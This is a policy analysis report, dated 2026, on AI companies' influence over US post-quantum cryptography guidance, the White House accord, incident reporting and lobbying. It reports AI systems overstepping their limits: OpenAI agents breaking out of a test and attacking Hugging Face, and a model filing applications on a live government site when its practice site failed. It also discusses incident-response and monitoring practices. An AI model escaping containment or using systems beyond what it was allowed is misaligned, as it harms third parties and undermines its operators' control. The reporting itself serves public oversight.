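An intelligence service can copy encrypted messages today and keep them until it can decrypt them, a practice that CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* calls "Harvest Now Decrypt Later". A diplomatic cable that must stay secret for 20 years therefore needs better protection now. Equipment is another reason to start early. Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA Calls for “Immediate” Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* notes that the cryptographic methods built into some hardware are particularly difficult to update, so a device bought with the old methods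 may have to be replaced.

### The plans that already existed

The US government had been preparing for quantum attacks for about ten years. In August 2024, roughly eight years after starting work, NIST published three encryption standards, including ML-KEM and ML-DSA, according to FedScoop's *NIST releases three encryption standards to prepare for future quantum attacks*. The NIST mathematician in charge of the project told administrators to start using them immediately.

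The NSA had set its own requirements for military and intelligence networks in September 2022, in a set of approved methods called CNSA 2.0. The original target for completing the change was 2035 (Nextgov, *NSA Releases Post-Quantum Algorithms, Aims for Full Implementation by 2035*, 2022). The requirements also say that new equipment for these networks must use quantum-resistant methods from 1 January 2027 (Otto, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, 2026). The December warning came 30 days before that date.

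In June 2026, President Trump ordered civilian agencies to move to post-quantum cryptography faster, but accounts of his deadlines differ. Otto reports that he moved the mandatory deadline for completing the migration from 2035 to 2030. Matishak and Martin report that the final deadline remained 2035, but that agencies must protect their most important systems by 2030 for keys and 2031 for signatures. In its memo *Execution of the Migration to Post Quantum Cryptography* (2026), the White House told agencies to remove as much quantum risk "as feasible" by the end of 2030, which is consistent with both accounts. Agencies had 120 days to submit their plans, so these were due before December.

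The order also told officials to propose rules requiring federal contractors to use the new standards by the end of 2030, according to a summary by the House Republican Policy Committee (2026). In September, CISA and a working group of the G7 countries urged organisations to speed up and warned that those that delayed might lose public contracts, Executive Gov reported.

### What the companies told the government

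In October, OpenAI published more than 300 mathematical results from an internal model, and some leading cryptographers feared that such models would find new ways to break codes, according to The Information's *OpenAI’s Math Breakthroughs Rattle Cryptography Leaders*.

On 30 November, Anthropic published four papers on lattices, based on work by unreleased Claude models. One describes a way for a quantum computer to solve some of the problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA faster than earlier methods could. It is faster only for keys far larger than anyone uses, and at real sizes it is much slower than existing methods. Anthropic said this lowered its long-term confidence in the kind of lattice that both standards use, but that the other three papers raised its confidence in less regular lattices. ETV Bharat's *US Tech Giants Back Government Push For Quantum-Safe Security* (2026) reproduces much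 of the announcement.

On Wednesday 2 December, the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director issued a joint statement about discoveries by AI companies, without naming the companies or the affected methods. A US official said the NSA's warning concerned a different discovery from those in Anthropic's papers, according to the Hindustan Times. The Financial Times reported that private findings by OpenAI and Anthropic had prompted the warning (cited in Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*).

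The advice supports the official's account. The NSA continued to recommend the lattice standards, which would be odd if it had just learned of a serious weakness in them. It told operators of classified and military networks to find and remove several older methods that it had never approved for those networks, including some that secure websites and cryptocurrencies. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, wrote that people should assume "anything that uses RSA or Elliptic Curve cryptography" was vulnerable. The undisclosed discovery therefore probably affects the older methods, although the NSA did not claim that anyone had broken or weakened them. The agency even suggested a larger version of RSA as a stopgap for systems that cannot yet switch to newer methods.

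In a joint statement that day, officials said they saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but a separate NSA notice described a "significant threat". Reuters could not reconcile the two. Both can be true, because the NSA was describing the discoveries together with future quantum computers, and a weakness can be serious without letting anyone read bank records immediately. That night, Prince said he had been briefed on something and told people "Do not underestimate it", which is harder to reconcile with the officials' statements.

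Late that evening, Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle issued a joint statement supporting the guidance. Elon Musk said he had missed a request to include SpaceX, so someone had organised the signatures, possibly a company or an official. The government had already published the guidance, and the companies' support alone is not evidence that they wrote it.

### What the disclosure changed

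| | Before 2 December | After the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended methods | NIST's post-quantum standards | The same |
| New equipment for classified and military networks | Quantum-resistant from 1 January 2027 | The same |
| Most important civilian systems | Protected by 2030 or 2031 | The same |
| The NSA's advice on pace | Move to stronger standards | "Immediately accelerate" the move |
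| Cloudflare's own target | A later date | 2027 |

The companies changed the urgency of the official advice, and possibly the order in which agencies will replace their systems, but not the end goal or any official deadline. The clearest new date was set by a private company, Cloudflare, and reported in KIberblick's *NSA bat OpenAI und Anthropic um Forschungspause* (2026).

The urgency might have come anyway. CyberScoop had earlier reported that the administration was already considering faster timelines because of data theft and progress in quantum computing. A security executive quoted by Infosecurity Magazine thought the NSA was reacting to an online rumour that AI had cracked a common form of RSA. But according to Faisal's summary, the New York Times reported that the NSA had approached OpenAI and Anthropic weeks before such rumours began. If that is right, the rumour may explain why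 officials went public that week, but they were already worried before it spread.

The British and German governments, by contrast, said they saw no immediate threat. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre repeated its target of January 2031 for early migration, and its chief technology officer said that about 70% of British internet traffic already had post-quantum protection. Richard Horne, who runs the centre, agreed that organisations with sensitive data should hurry, but advised a "measured approach" for most users, who would gain more from improving their security in general.

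While staff spend months listing every use of RSA, they are not fixing the ordinary flaws that let most attackers in. Free Press Journal's *AI Fear* cites a security executive who doubts that organisations with little money can keep up. At a hospital with two security engineers, an urgent official warning about encryption could weaken security if it delays more basic repairs.

### Checking a discovery that nobody may see

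A mathematical claim should be easier for officials to verify than a claim about how dangerous a model is. If a company hands over a complete method for breaking a code, a competent mathematician can check the argument and test it on small examples. The NSA employs such mathematicians. According to KIberblick's summary of the New York Times report, the agency had also spent months using AI to test encryption standards and kept the results secret.

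Even so, officials wrote that they had reached their assessment "in consultation with these technology companies", according to the NSA. The companies know things that are not in the written method, such as how quickly their models are improving and whether the next one is likely to get further. Officials who want to know how much time they have depend heavily on the companies for the answer.

Outside experts could check only what Anthropic had published. The company showed its papers to the government and the newly formed Cryptography Incident Review Group before releasing them. Free Press Journal cites interviews that five of the group's members gave to Fortune. One said the method would need unrealistic computing resources, and another expected improvements but saw a very large gap between the theory and a practical attack. None of them advised stopping the migration, because organisations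 that stopped would keep using RSA, which a quantum computer could break far more easily.

No outsider has published a comparable review of the secret discovery. Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, reports that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but still thought businesses should upgrade quickly. These experts were judging the public evidence, which does not include the discovery that worried the NSA.

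The secrecy may partly be the government's choice. The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team in close contact with the agency. Neither the NSA nor the companies have confirmed this, and it is not known whether the companies agreed. OpenAI had reportedly already kept its cryptography research separate from the rest of the company.

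There is a good case for such a request, because a method for breaking a widely used code would be worth stealing and AI companies have had plenty of security problems. But the NSA's work also includes breaking codes, so it could have an interest in keeping a weakness secret while foreign targets still use the old methods. Its public advice is some evidence against that motive, because the weakness becomes less useful as more people follow the advice. The official warning would be easier to trust if people with no role in spying, such as a small panel of academics with security clearances, assessed the secret findings.

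If the report is right, the companies influenced the NSA's priorities, and the agency then tried to influence their research by asking them to stop a whole line of work. The companies are not known to have asked for anything as specific, such as a particular rule or deadline.

### Who sells the remedy

The argument that the companies were marketing themselves is weaker for December than for April. Anyone can use NIST's public standards, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic mainly sells encryption. Anthropic also played down its published result, when a company looking for a sales pitch could have written a much scarier announcement. The result still brought Anthropic attention less than two weeks after it listed its shares, and some security experts thought even the modest version was overblown.

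Some of the other signatories have more to gain. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle rent out computing services, and a customer with old equipment may find it easier to move to one of them than to replace everything itself. Trump's June order already encourages agencies to move systems to secure cloud services. Cloudflare sells protection for websites. AI developers could also sell models for finding outdated encryption in old code, tedious work that programmers will be happy to hand over.

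Investors expected some companies to profit. Shares in CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks rose more than 13% the next morning, and the quantum computing companies D-Wave and IonQ gained 11% and more than 15% respectively. None of the four signed the companies' statement. Bitcoin, which depends on elliptic curve cryptography, fell to its lowest price in two years. These changes show that a vague warning can move a lot of money, but they don't show that anyone issued it for that purpose.

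The warning may be correct even though the companies that gave it sell a remedy. But only the companies, the government and the few people they have briefed can examine the secret discovery behind it. The strongest evidence that the warning was sound is that the NSA, which has its own experts and nothing to sell, repeated it. However, the NSA did not claim that any current method was broken.

### The law that protects companies when they share warnings

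A company that finds a threat may have legal reasons to keep quiet. Customers might sue if it shares data about them, and a regulator might use what it learns against the company. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 reduces these risks for companies that voluntarily share information about threats and defences with each other or with the government. It offers several protections:

- Courts must dismiss lawsuits over sharing that follows the act's rules.
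- Companies can exchange information about threats without breaking antitrust law, which otherwise restricts cooperation between competitors.
- The public cannot use freedom of information laws to obtain what companies share with the government.
- Regulators cannot use the shared information to punish a company's lawful activities, though it can inform new security rules.

In return, companies must remove personal information that they know has nothing to do with the threat. The act does not require anyone to report anything.

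Congress wrote the act mainly with hackers and malicious software in mind, but its definition of a threat indicator includes information about security vulnerabilities, so a mathematical weakness in a widely used code would probably qualify. To be protected from lawsuits, a company generally has to share the information through a channel run by the Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent department. A company that went straight to the NSA might keep its disclosure confidential but have weaker legal protection.

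Confidentiality makes this influence hard to trace. Suppose an AI company reports a weakness to officials and recommends that agencies buy a certain kind of product. If officials later give the same advice, a journalist cannot use a freedom of information request to compare it with the company's recommendation. It is sensible to keep the weakness secret until people have fixed it, but keeping the recommendation secret after that mostly protects the company and the officials from awkward questions.

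Congress has renewed the act only for short periods. It let the act lapse on 30 September 2025, revived it that November until the end of January 2026, and then extended it to 30 September 2026. Information that companies shared before that date remains protected, but unless Congress extended the act again, it does not cover anything they told the government about encryption in October or November 2026.

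## The White House accord: what companies asked for and what they got

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Reports of similar incidents at other companies followed. By September, OpenAI and Anthropic were asking for tighter limits on their own industry. President Trump responded on 29 September with a voluntary one-page agreement, which six companies signed. Both developers had published their requests only weeks earlier, which makes it easier than usual to compare those requests with the agreement.

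### What the developers asked for

On 9 September Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, wrote that the prospect of AI speeding up its own development "demands more than voluntary commitments", according to The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*. He asked Congress to pass binding national rules on testing, independent assessment, cybersecurity and incident reporting before it adjourned in December. The request also included "pre-deployment evaluation gates", according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*. Such gates are checks that a model must pass before its developer can release it.

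OpenAI had previously resisted regulation. NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models* reports that critics close to the White House thought AI companies were lobbying for rules that would protect their dominance and raise costs for smaller competitors. OpenAI's proposal partly addresses this concern. It would cover only the few companies that build the most powerful models and would not restrict open models, so small developers would have no compliance costs at first. The critics still have a point, because rules based on capability would apply to a rival as soon as it caught up, which is also when the public would most need them to apply.

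Lehane did not endorse a particular federal bill, as Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reglas federales obligatorias para la seguridad de la IA avanzada* (2026) points out. A company that calls for regulation without backing a bill has not accepted any specific definitions, thresholds or penalties, and remains free to oppose whatever Congress drafts.

Anthropic's Dario Amodei published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. According to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026), he proposed three steps: outside evaluators embedded in the companies, coordination between developers on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match it, and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, posted "Dario is right".

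A developer can let evaluators in without anyone's permission, but coordinating the pace of development is harder. A company that slows down alone may lose customers to its rivals, while competitors that agree to slow down together risk breaking antitrust law. So even if every developer wanted to slow down, Amodei would still need the government's help, probably an exemption from Congress or at least some assurance that the government would not sue.

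Not every developer wanted an industry-wide slowdown. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied that one was unnecessary and cited his own company's decision to delay a model. Nvidia's Jensen Huang said at the White House that "there's no conflict between innovation, technology and safety", according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. If he is right, there is little reason to slow down. Nvidia sells the chips that developers use to train models, so a slowdown would probably reduce its sales.

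### The four commitments

The accord's full title is "White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Trump signed it with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. According to the text quoted in The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence*, each company promises to do four things:

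1. Monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as their developers intend) during training and use, especially around cyber, biological and chemical threats, and make sure that the models do not hack into systems.
2. Give an internal team the power to check that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. Have an independent external auditor or evaluator assess whether the controls work.
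4. Appoint an independent committee of board directors to receive reports from the internal and external reviewers and make sure that the company acts on them.

National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* explains that banks and listed companies already manage risk in much the same way. According to the article, an advantage of this approach is that, as AI changes quickly, a requirement to have working controls may stay useful longer than a rule about how to build a model.

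The third commitment requires the auditor to assess only whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what the controls are meant to do. An auditor could therefore truthfully report that a weak alarm works as designed. The accord gives no role to government testing institutes, which instead try to find out what a model can do and how dangerous that is.

The accord also has no penalties, names no agency to supervise the companies, and doesn't require anyone to publish an audit. National Law Review adds that it sets no standards for an auditor's qualifications, independence or methods, so each company can choose and pay its own. *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026) argues for rules for auditors, partly because firms that do the work properly could be undercut by firms that don't.

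The four commitments also leave out several of the September requests. They do not require a company to pass a test before releasing a model, to slow down, or to tell the government when something goes wrong. The signatories agree to meet regularly to write safety standards, and they accept that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

### How someone might enforce it

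Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". When asked about misuse, he said the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA could deal with bad actors. Duball notes that Trump did not mention the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection and competition agency, which may be able to enforce a public promise most directly.

The FTC Act bans deceptive business practices. Under the FTC's *Policy Statement on Deception* (1983), a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable customer about something that would affect their decisions. The companies said the accord's controls would give customers and the public confidence in their technology. If a company then falsely told customers that an independent auditor had checked its controls, the FTC could demand the company's records, compare them with the claim and bring a case.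 Londono (2026) of the Cato Institute mentions this route in passing in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*.

The commission generally cannot fine a company for a first deception of this kind. It usually obtains an order that forbids the conduct and may require years of outside assessments, so a company that lied about its AI audits could be ordered to undergo audits. If the company breaks the order, the commission can seek large penalties. Facebook, now Meta, agreed in 2019 to pay $5 billion to settle charges that it had violated a 2012 order on privacy.

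This remedy has serious limits, however:

- The wording is vague. It would be hard to prove that a company's controls were not "robust", and much easier to prove that it had not hired an auditor it claimed to have hired.
- The law punishes misleading statements rather than weak safeguards. A company could announce that it was leaving the accord and then drop its audits without deceiving anyone from that point on.
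- The commission would have to show that the promise mattered to customers. Hugging Face was attacked by OpenAI's agents, and it makes no difference to that sort of victim what OpenAI told the people who buy its products.
- A case would normally begin after something had gone wrong and could take years.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump on AI, wrote that securities law and other existing powers would penalise companies that fail to fix problems found by their controls or auditors, according to a Reuters report in The Standard. This is plausible for companies with public shareholders, who can sue if a company misleads them about a serious risk. But if companies are penalised for ignoring problems that auditors find, they have an incentive to choose auditors who find fewer problems, and the accord lets them choose. AI safety advocates told Reuters that such laws act only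 after harm has occurred.

### The Super Intelligence Force and incident reports

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October. Jay Clayton, Emil Michael, Andrew Ferguson and Scott Kupor lead it. Trump had earlier chosen Ferguson to chair the FTC and Kupor to run the federal personnel office. The group adopted its charter on 15 October, which gave it 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI. The group also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cyber risks, biological risks and control of models, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026).

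Clayton and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross run a working group on the accord. Michael is in charge of building a system for developers to warn the government about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the first meeting did not discuss new laws or rules.

By then the group had already made a demand that went beyond the accord. In October, Anthropic disclosed that a model had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on the State Department's live website in May and August. The model was supposed to fill in a practice version, but that had failed to load, so it found the real site. None of the applications was processed. Anthropic itself reported this and other incidents to the government, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). The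 leaders of the Super Intelligence Force responded that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and said they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "a failure to take responsibility".

The companies had been slow to detect and disclose incidents. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by an executive at a security company, gives three examples. A false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days, OpenAI took 84 days to notify Australia of a breach, and Google took about four months to confirm one.

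These delays have different causes. Anthropic could not report the police tip before it knew about it, so demanding faster reports would not have helped during those 72 days, though better monitoring might have. A reporting deadline is more useful when a company already knows about an incident and keeps quiet.

On 16 October, the day after the group's first meeting, NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) set out ten voluntary practices for developers that train or test AI agents. The document defines a "control incident" as an incident in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that compromise its operator's limits. The visa applications would probably qualify. Actions an agent takes in obeying a hacker's hidden instructions would not, because the agencies treat them as instructed. A near-miss is an event that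 could easily have become a control incident.

The advice on prevention is for developers to restrict agents' internet access to approved addresses where possible, limit communication between agents, and expect agents to find and exploit security weaknesses frequently. Before restarting agents after an incident, developers should check that their monitoring and shutdown systems work.

The reporting advice is weaker than the Force's language. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* says developers should meet any legal duty to report cybersecurity incidents to CISA, and should voluntarily tell CAISSI and the NSA about control incidents and near-misses. The White House says it will not tolerate late reports, but the agencies that would receive many of them treat reporting as optional. No penalty is stated, though there may be a discretionary one. Three days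 after the practices appeared, Michael, who is building the reporting system, said export controls were an appropriate way to keep companies in line.

Honest reports can also expose a company to lawsuits. Hoefer points out that a good report explains what failed and when engineers knew about it, which is what a plaintiff would want to know. OpenAI already faces a class action over the Hugging Face attack. The 2015 law on sharing cyber threat information might not protect a voluntary report to CAISSI or the NSA, even if Congress renews it. Mandatory reporting would solve part of this problem, because cautious lawyers could no longer advise a company to stay silent. It would work better with a rule that limits the use of reports in court but still allows lawsuits over the incident itself.

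OpenAI's request for mandatory incident reporting, made five weeks before the practices appeared, probably did not cause them. The White House had already directed NIST to work on AI incidents in its July 2025 AI Action Plan, and NIST held a workshop on the subject in May 2026, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. More than 400 people from government, companies, universities and other groups took part, MeriTalk reports.

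Developers had a better chance to influence the details, because members of a NIST consortium group on AI agents commented on the practices before publication. NIST planned that group for organisations that build and evaluate highly capable agents. These organisations have the most relevant experience, but the advice also applies to them. Without the members' comments and the earlier drafts, it is impossible to tell whether the members improved the practices, weakened them or did both.

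### The first deadlines

The accord set no deadlines. Officials and company leaders agreed on some at their meeting on 3 December, according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). Besides hiring an auditor by 31 December, each company is to form its internal team and announce a process for putting internal controls in place, according to a White House statement quoted by CNA. By 31 January 2027, the target date for the first board committee reviews, the companies are to have "minimum internal standards" for those controls.

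The dates make the promises easier to check. A journalist can ask Meta on 1 January who its auditor is, and a refusal to answer would be embarrassing. If a company names an auditor it has not hired, the FTC would have a much clearer case than it would in a dispute over what "robust" means.

The deadlines are a poor guide to the quality of the audits, though. Four weeks is a short time to find an auditor, agree on access and settle what it will examine, so a company may well choose a firm it already works with. OpenAI had promised four private evaluators extensive access and might need only to extend one of those agreements. The sequence is also odd, since the companies are to hire auditors a month before they must have minimum standards for the controls that the auditors will check. That could be useful if the auditors help write the standards, but they would then be assessing rules they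 had helped write.

### Who got what

| Request | Who wanted it | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Binding national rules | OpenAI and Anthropic | None. The accord says a law may make sense later |
| Evaluation gates before release | OpenAI | None in the accord |
| Independent assessment | OpenAI | A voluntary promise, with auditors chosen by the companies |
| Evaluators embedded in companies | Anthropic, then OpenAI | The companies' own pledges. The accord requires only an external auditor or evaluator |
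| Mandatory incident reporting | OpenAI | Voluntary practices and a warning from the White House |
| A coordinated slower pace | Anthropic, with public support from Altman and Musk | None. The companies will meet to discuss standards |
| International coordination | Anthropic and OpenAI | None in the accord |
| No industry-wide slowdown | Meta | Granted, in effect |

The accord can be read as the industry writing its own rules. The companies choose the auditors, set the standards and decide what to publish, and they face no penalty if they fail. Representative Ro Khanna complained in The Standard that the president was trusting people with "a huge profit motive". The accord's opening principle, that every company is responsible for developing "its own technology" safely, also suits Meta's position much better than Amodei's. Zuckerberg welcomed the agreement as "a significant positive step",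 according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

The other reading, which fits the record of OpenAI and Anthropic better, is that the president refused what the leading developers wanted. They asked for binding rules or a coordinated slowdown, and got an accord that mostly commits them to steps they had already offered or could have taken alone. Trump had long opposed new AI rules and continued to oppose them after the signing. He may not have been the only obstacle. House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that technology had made an earlier House report on AI obsolete and that consensus was "elusive", so Congress might have passed nothing even with a willing president.

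A sceptic would add that OpenAI may not have minded losing. It asked a divided Congress to pass a major law within three months and didn't name a bill, so the request was unlikely to succeed. It still brought the company favourable attention after an embarrassing summer, while OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public. OpenAI's endorsement of four California bills, including some it had lobbied against, is better evidence of a real change of mind. But those bills had already reached the governor, so the endorsement came too late to help them much.

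OpenAI and Anthropic did gain something from the accord, because Meta, Google, Nvidia and xAI made the same promises. If all six keep them, a company that spends money on audits will be at less of a disadvantage. Trump also gained, because he could show voters a response to public concern about AI five weeks before the midterm elections without imposing new rules. The Standard cites a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which three-quarters of Americans worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm.

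So far, the accord suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic had little influence over whether the United States would regulate AI. Meta and Nvidia got the outcome they wanted, but Trump's own views are enough to explain it, so it is not good evidence of their influence. The industry has much more influence over the content of the standards, because the accord leaves the six companies to write them. If Congress later turns those standards into law, as the text suggests it might, the companies will have written a good part of the rules that OpenAI asked for and Trump refused.

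## Lobbying, campaign money and the state laws on outside audits

Like companies in other industries, AI developers also hire lobbyists and take sides on bills, and they or their executives fund election campaigns. Supplying the government may make these efforts more effective, because officials who need something from a company have a reason to talk to it. In the third quarter of 2026, for example, OpenAI's lobbyists contacted the Commerce Department, which houses the institute that tests OpenAI's models. One of the company's declared lobbying topics was security testing of frontier models.

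### What the companies spend in Washington

The 2026 figures below come from companies' quarterly federal lobbying filings, as given in Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). The 2025 totals for Meta and Google come from Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025). The 2025 upper limits for the other three companies follow from their earlier peaks, as described in UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records*.

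| Company | July–September 2025 | July–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | $5.8 million | No comparable figure |
| Google | $3.6 million | No comparable figure |
| Nvidia | At most $2 million | $2.15 million |
| Anthropic | At most just over $1 million | $2.11 million |
| OpenAI | At most $1 million | $1.53 million |

Meta and Google have long spent more on lobbying than the newer AI companies, but the newer companies are catching up fast. Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) reports that Meta spent $7.1 million and Google $2.9 million in the first quarter of 2026. Anthropic's quarterly spending grew almost sixfold in a year and a half, from $360,000 in the first quarter of 2025.

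*Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), from the news division of the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), puts the combined lobbying spending of OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia at about $7.5 million for the quarter, nearly 60% more than a year earlier. The three filings total only $5.79 million. Infobae attributes the gap to the companies' different accounting methods, but that cannot explain it, because the filed amounts add up to the same total whichever method each company used. POGO may have added payments that outside lobbying firms reported separately. Its growth rate is still useful if it counted the same way in both years.

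These five companies and Microsoft paid for 324 lobbyists in the second quarter of 2026, according to Issue One, a group that campaigns on money in politics. That is about three lobbyists for every five members of Congress.

Some of this spending responds to government pressure. PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026), which summarises a Financial Times report, lists federal rules on releasing new models among the main lobbying topics after the government halted Anthropic's Fable 5 in June. OpenAI also lobbied on antitrust protection for companies that share information, which a joint slowdown might require.

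Lobbying filings list the topics a company lobbied on but not the positions it took. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) notes that a company that lists a bill may support one clause and oppose another. In the 2026 election, Anthropic paid for a large campaign in favor of regulation, which contradicts the claim by Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI Action to POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation".

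### Two campaigns with opposite aims

Most of the AI industry's election money went through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they do not coordinate with candidates.

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz launched the interest group Leading the Future in August 2025. Its $125 million came from donors including the firm's founders and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. The group wants light federal regulation that would override state laws. Another group, Public First, wants stricter rules, and its fundraising arm collected $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. Anthropic's $40 million is about seven times what the company reported spending on federal lobbying in the first nine months of 2026.

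Meta set up its own committees, one of which pledged "tens of millions" to state candidates friendly to AI (Lau, Tolentino and Lennett, 2025, *November 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Elon Musk put more than $445 million into the election, far more than either network, though he has many interests besides AI.

NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives the results soon after the election, when two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided:

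| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |

The higher success rate is weak evidence of Leading the Future's influence, because it backed many candidates in safe seats. Most of its candidates in competitive races lost, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. One was Senator Darline Graham of South Carolina, whom it and a closely linked committee spent $4.8 million to support.

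Leading the Future's best-known success was the defeat of Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law, in a Democratic primary for Congress in June. It spent $8 million against him, but Public First spent $15 million for him, so money from these two networks does not explain why he lost. The campaign against him may still have frightened other politicians. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group, thinks the aim was to stop lawmakers from "sticking their necks out" on AI safety. If that worked, election results would not show it, because the effect would be that lawmakers did not introduce bills they otherwise would have.

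Public First helped elect Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who wrote major AI laws in California and Colorado. Both already supported regulation, so Anthropic's money may have affected who holds the seats but did not change their minds.

Brockman used his own money to help fund a campaign for light regulation, then signed the White House accord for OpenAI, which had just asked Congress for binding rules. In September he backed out of giving another $25 million. Both he and OpenAI favour national rules over separate state ones, but they seem to have wanted rather different national rules.

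Close ties to an administration can become a liability for developers when the other party wins Congress. Democrats won both chambers after many of them had campaigned against the technology industry. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), WilmerHale, a law firm that advises companies, expects the new majorities to investigate how relationships with developers have affected Pentagon purchasing and whether staff changes have harmed CAISI's independence. It also expects questions about companies' donations to the White House ballroom project.

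### People who change sides

Several people have moved between government and the industry, or between government and groups that the industry funds:

- Brad Carson, a Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Republican, both sat in Congress before they founded Public First, according to Gold (2025), in *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*.
- Caroline Zier worked at the Pentagon and now leads OpenAI's work on limits to military use.
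- Scott Kupor of the Super Intelligence Force was a managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz.
- Collin Burns went from Anthropic to his four days as head of the government's testing institute.

These moves give companies knowledge and contacts, but none is evidence that a policy changed. Zier presumably knows what the Pentagon will accept in a contract, which would help OpenAI negotiate. Her knowledge might also help the Pentagon if she can explain its needs to OpenAI's engineers. The institute probably lost a rare expert because of Burns's connection to a developer.

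### How California's audit bill changed

State legislatures publish their drafts and often record who asked for changes, so influence is easier to trace there than in the White House. California's SB 813 is a good example.

The bill was originally about how long occupational therapists must keep patient records. By April 2025 its author, Senator Jerry McNerney, had replaced that text with a plan for the state's attorney general to approve private bodies that would certify AI models. Developers of certified models would have had a defence against lawsuits over injuries or property damage. A group called Fathom sponsored the plan.

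Senate staff described the defence as "near total immunity" in an analysis reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). Even a careless developer would have escaped liability, as long as it had not intended the harm. Consumer lawyers, children's advocacy groups and technology policy groups asked McNerney to remove the defence. He first replaced it with a presumption that the developer had taken proper care, which a victim could try to rebut. The committee's record directly links this change to the critics' objections. The January 2026 draft dropped the presumption too.

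The January draft also had a new state commission approve these private bodies. By June, the commission was also to write basic and more demanding safety standards. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) records two objections. Encode, an AI advocacy group, wanted the legislature to appoint some of the members, and McNerney agreed. The California Chamber of Commerce argued that seven commissioners could not know enough to set standards for fields as different as health care and transport. The final law drops the commission and gives its remaining tasks to an existing agency. This change fits the chamber's objection, but a wish to save money could also explain it.

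Accountants seem to have benefited from changes McNerney agreed to in July. These gave a practising accountant a seat on the commission and defined basic compliance partly in terms of "internal controls", a phrase from financial auditing. The committee attributes the changes to unnamed stakeholders. The final law kept the phrase and defines an audit as a check on the controls a company needs to obey state law. The June draft went further and called for the most expert auditors to verify that a model's level of risk was appropriate. Like the audit promise in the White House accord, the new definition focuses more on a company's procedures than on how dangerous its model is.

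The final bill passed the Assembly by 67 votes to 6 and the Senate by 37 to 0. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 9 September, together with AB 1405, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's bill to register AI auditors.

OpenAI announced its support for both bills on the day the governor signed them, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was among the registered supporters or opponents of SB 813 in July, when McNerney was still amending the bill. They may have talked to legislators privately, but the record gives no reason to credit them with the result. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both bills because it did not want a separate Californian system.

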